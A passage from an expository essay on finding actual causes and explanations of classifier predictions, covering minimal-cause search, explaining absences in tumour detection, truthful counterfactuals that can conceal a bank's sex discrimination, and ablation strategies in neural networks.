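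The method finds two causes, the high expenses and the negative cashflow. Without the high expenses, and with the other features following their equations, the score is 0.41. Changing the negative cashflow alone leaves the score high, because under this applicant's background conditions unsecured exposure would then appear. If the tester also holds unsecured exposure at its actual value, the score falls below the threshold.

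To find causes like these, a program has to decide for every feature whether to change it, hold it at its actual value or let it follow its equation. With $n$ features there are up to $3^n$ combinations, about 23 trillion for 28 features. Strobel and colleagues avoid running the network on each one:

1. Choose a set of features to change, starting with single features. Skip any set that contains a cause already found.
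2. Leave open whether to hold each of the other features or let it follow its equation, and calculate the lowest and highest scores that the network could give.
3. If every possible score leaves the prediction unchanged, discard the whole group of combinations. If every possible score changes it, the set is a cause.
4. Otherwise, settle one of the open features both ways and repeat the calculation for each half.

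The method produces a complete list of minimal causes, which matched the results of an exhaustive search whenever both finished. With a three-minute limit, it completed every run with up to 28 features, but a third of the runs with 30 features and all of those with 34 timed out.

Of 115 completed runs on artificial problems, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% had exactly one and 18.3% had none. Nearly 30% had at least fifteen minimal causes. A tool that returns a single cause would therefore have given an incomplete answer in most of these runs. The percentages don't transfer to real applications, because Strobel and colleagues generated the equations at random and counted an outcome as changed only if the network's score moved by more than 0.3.

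They also tested a more realistic network, which flags households receiving American food assistance for review of possible payment errors. It has 20 yes/no features, ten of which follow from the others under the programme's rules. For example, whether a household passes the income test depends partly on whether its gross income is low. The network flagged 11 different profiles in the test data, and the method found a median of 23 minimal causes per profile.

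Treating the features as independent raised the median to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 14.9% were spurious, meaning that the network no longer changed its prediction once the dependent features had changed as the rules require. Only 14.8% exactly matched a cause found with the rules in place. These shares are weak evidence about other networks because they come from so few profiles. The label "spurious" applies to changes in a household's circumstances, and the network would still respond if somebody entered a high income and left the income test marked as passed.

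Ignoring dependencies between features can also hide small causes. For another applicant in the loan example, the lack of a high income is a cause by itself, because changing it also changes expenses and other features. If the method treats the features as independent, no single feature is enough, and it returns three pairs instead. Apparent overdetermination by separate features may therefore be a single cause that acts through several of them.

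### Explaining that something is absent

A single-factor test can find too many causes as well as too few. Suppose a classifier checks a hundred regions of a brain scan and reports a tumour if it finds one in any of them. If a patient has two tumours, the report is overdetermined, and removing either one alone leaves it unchanged. If a patient has none, the report "no tumour" depends on all hundred regions, since a tumour in any of them would have changed it. The test then correctly returns a hundred causes, but such a long list explains very little.

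Chockler and Halpern apply a fuller definition of explanation to this problem. Roughly, an explanation is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the prediction in every case considered, and at least one of the facts must belong to an actual cause. A prediction can have several explanations. A classifier may label a picture "cat" because of the ears and nose, and equally because of the tail and hind paws.

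For "no tumour", they relax the guarantee to a high probability. Tumours are rare, so if the cases are scans of the general population, nearly all of them get the answer "no tumour" whichever pixels we hold fixed, and almost any single pixel seems to guarantee it. They therefore recommend using scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and requiring a probability very close to 1. An explanation then has to cover all the likely sites. Knowledge of the subject can simplify the explanation. If tumours have a minimum size, a grid of healthy pixels spaced more closely than that is enough to rule them out.

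This definition seems right, and it resembles how a radiologist would explain the finding, by pointing to the most suspicious places and saying why they are harmless. But it doesn't come with a working tool. Chockler and Halpern report that no existing system could explain absences, because the usual systems first rank pixels by importance, and every part of a healthy brain matters equally.

### Citing income and concealing sex

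As in the case of Alice, whose lender could truthfully cite her lack of property, a bank can hide discrimination without saying anything false. In an example from Asher and colleagues, a bank refuses a woman who earns €50,000 and tells her that she would have received the loan with an income of €100,000. That may be true even if a man with her actual income would also have received it. Compare two banks that could have refused her:

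| Change to her application | Bank 1 accepts men *or* incomes of €100,000 | Bank 2 accepts men *with* incomes of €100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income of €100,000 | Accept | Refuse |
| Male | Accept | Refuse |
| Both | Accept | Accept |

Bank 1 comes from Asher and colleagues' example. They call a prediction overdetermined when at least two separate minimal changes would each produce it, so in their sense the acceptance, rather than the refusal, is overdetermined. The refusal depends on both her sex and her income, so changing only her sex reveals the bias, as it did for Alice.

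At Bank 2, the refusal is overdetermined, because being a woman and earning €50,000 are each enough for it. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that it would have refused a man with the same application. A single-factor test confirms this, even though the bank refuses women at every income. I think this case is more worrying, since an honest auditor could miss the discrimination.

Asher and colleagues propose conditions for a "fair and adequate" explanation. They start from the idea that people ask for explanations when a decision surprises them, and that a good explanation corrects whatever led them to expect something else. The bank's list of counterfactuals has to meet these conditions:

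- If the applicant overlooked a feature, the list includes a change to features she had not considered that would have led to acceptance.
- If she was wrong about the value she needed, for example because she thought €50,000 was enough, the list includes a change to that feature that would have worked.
- For every prejudicial factor that affects her, the list includes a counterfactual that exposes it, such as "a man with your income would have received the loan".

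The changed cases must also lie within a set distance of the actual one, so that the applicant can still learn something from them about her own application. A combination of entries on the form may reveal a prejudicial factor, such as her sex, even if the form has no entry for it.

The third condition prevents Bank 1 from mentioning only income, but it may not catch Bank 2. Under Asher and colleagues' formal definition, a dependency is biased only if changing the prejudicial factor alone alters the decision, and for this applicant it doesn't. An auditor should therefore also change sex in combination with other features, for example by comparing men and women who earn €100,000.

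Even Bank 1 can make the truth hard to find. Asher and colleagues model the exchange as a game between the applicant and an uncooperative bank. If she can only ask for "another explanation", the bank can give all the irrelevant ones first, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of features. If she can ask about particular changes, her search is easier, but it still belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. She does much better if the bank must correct or complete claims she makes, such as that her salary should have been enough. The number of steps then grows only in proportion to the length of the explanation she needs. So a right to have the bank answer specific claims would help her more than a right to one counterfactual that the bank chooses.

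### Remedies and what they cost

Removing factors together can reveal these causes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A layer with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search that removes the component with the largest effect, then the one with the largest effect in what remains, and so on. This works at (1,1,1) if the tester uses the total score, since $x_3$ has the largest effect and removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ next changes the output. If the tester looks only at the output, every first step has an effect of zero, so there is no basis for choosing which component to remove first.

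Testers can keep the number of combinations manageable by limiting them to a small group. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a group of neurons that a researcher would otherwise report as a whole, which takes 1,024 runs for a group of ten. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets the standard that removing any combination of unimportant components should leave the output unchanged. Removing them all at once is not enough to check this, because their effects can cancel out. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score the same, but removing either one alone changes it.

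*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* recommends removing a feature's direction from the activations, which disables every unit that carries it. This takes a single run, but the tester has to know the direction, and other information may lie along it. *The Kinetics of Training* recommends examining a model soon after an ability appears, before the copies form. That shows how the ability arose, but the finished model has different weights, so it doesn't show what that model would have predicted without some component.

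Mueller recommends adding factors where they are absent as well as removing them where they are present. Adding $x_3$ to (0,0,0) changes the output to 1, so this test finds a factor that removing single factors from (1,1,1) misses. In general, removal is good at finding factors that are all needed, and addition is good at finding factors that are each enough. But both tests miss $x_1$ and $x_2$. Removing either from (1,1,1) leaves the output at 1 because of $x_3$, and adding either to (0,0,0) leaves it at 0 because the other is missing. Addition also tests a different case from the one being explained, so it shows that $x_3$ can produce the output but not that it did so in the original case.

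Reporting all the minimal causes avoids these gaps, but the list may be too long to use. One household in the food assistance study had 96. Strobel and colleagues can limit the search to causes with few features, which people also find easier to understand. In the artificial problems, however, a limit of eight features would have missed about 40% of the causes.

The Halpern–Pearl definition requires that some choice of facts to hold fixed reveal a dependence. Instead of searching all the choices for one that does, Urbaniak and colleagues draw many at random and average the results to estimate a graded score. They prove that, under certain conditions, a factor's exact score is positive only if the factor is an actual cause. The sample can still miss a dependence that only a rare choice reveals, and the score depends on how the tester draws the choices.

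Urbaniak and colleagues describe the *degree of responsibility*, which Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 and which puts some of this information into a single number. If $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on a factor, the factor's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$. At (1,1,0), the output already depends on $x_1$, so $k$ is 0 and the responsibility of $x_1$ is 1. At (1,1,1), $x_3$ has to change first, so the responsibility of $x_1$ is ½. The responsibility of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is also ½ there, although a single-factor test would show no effect for any of the three.
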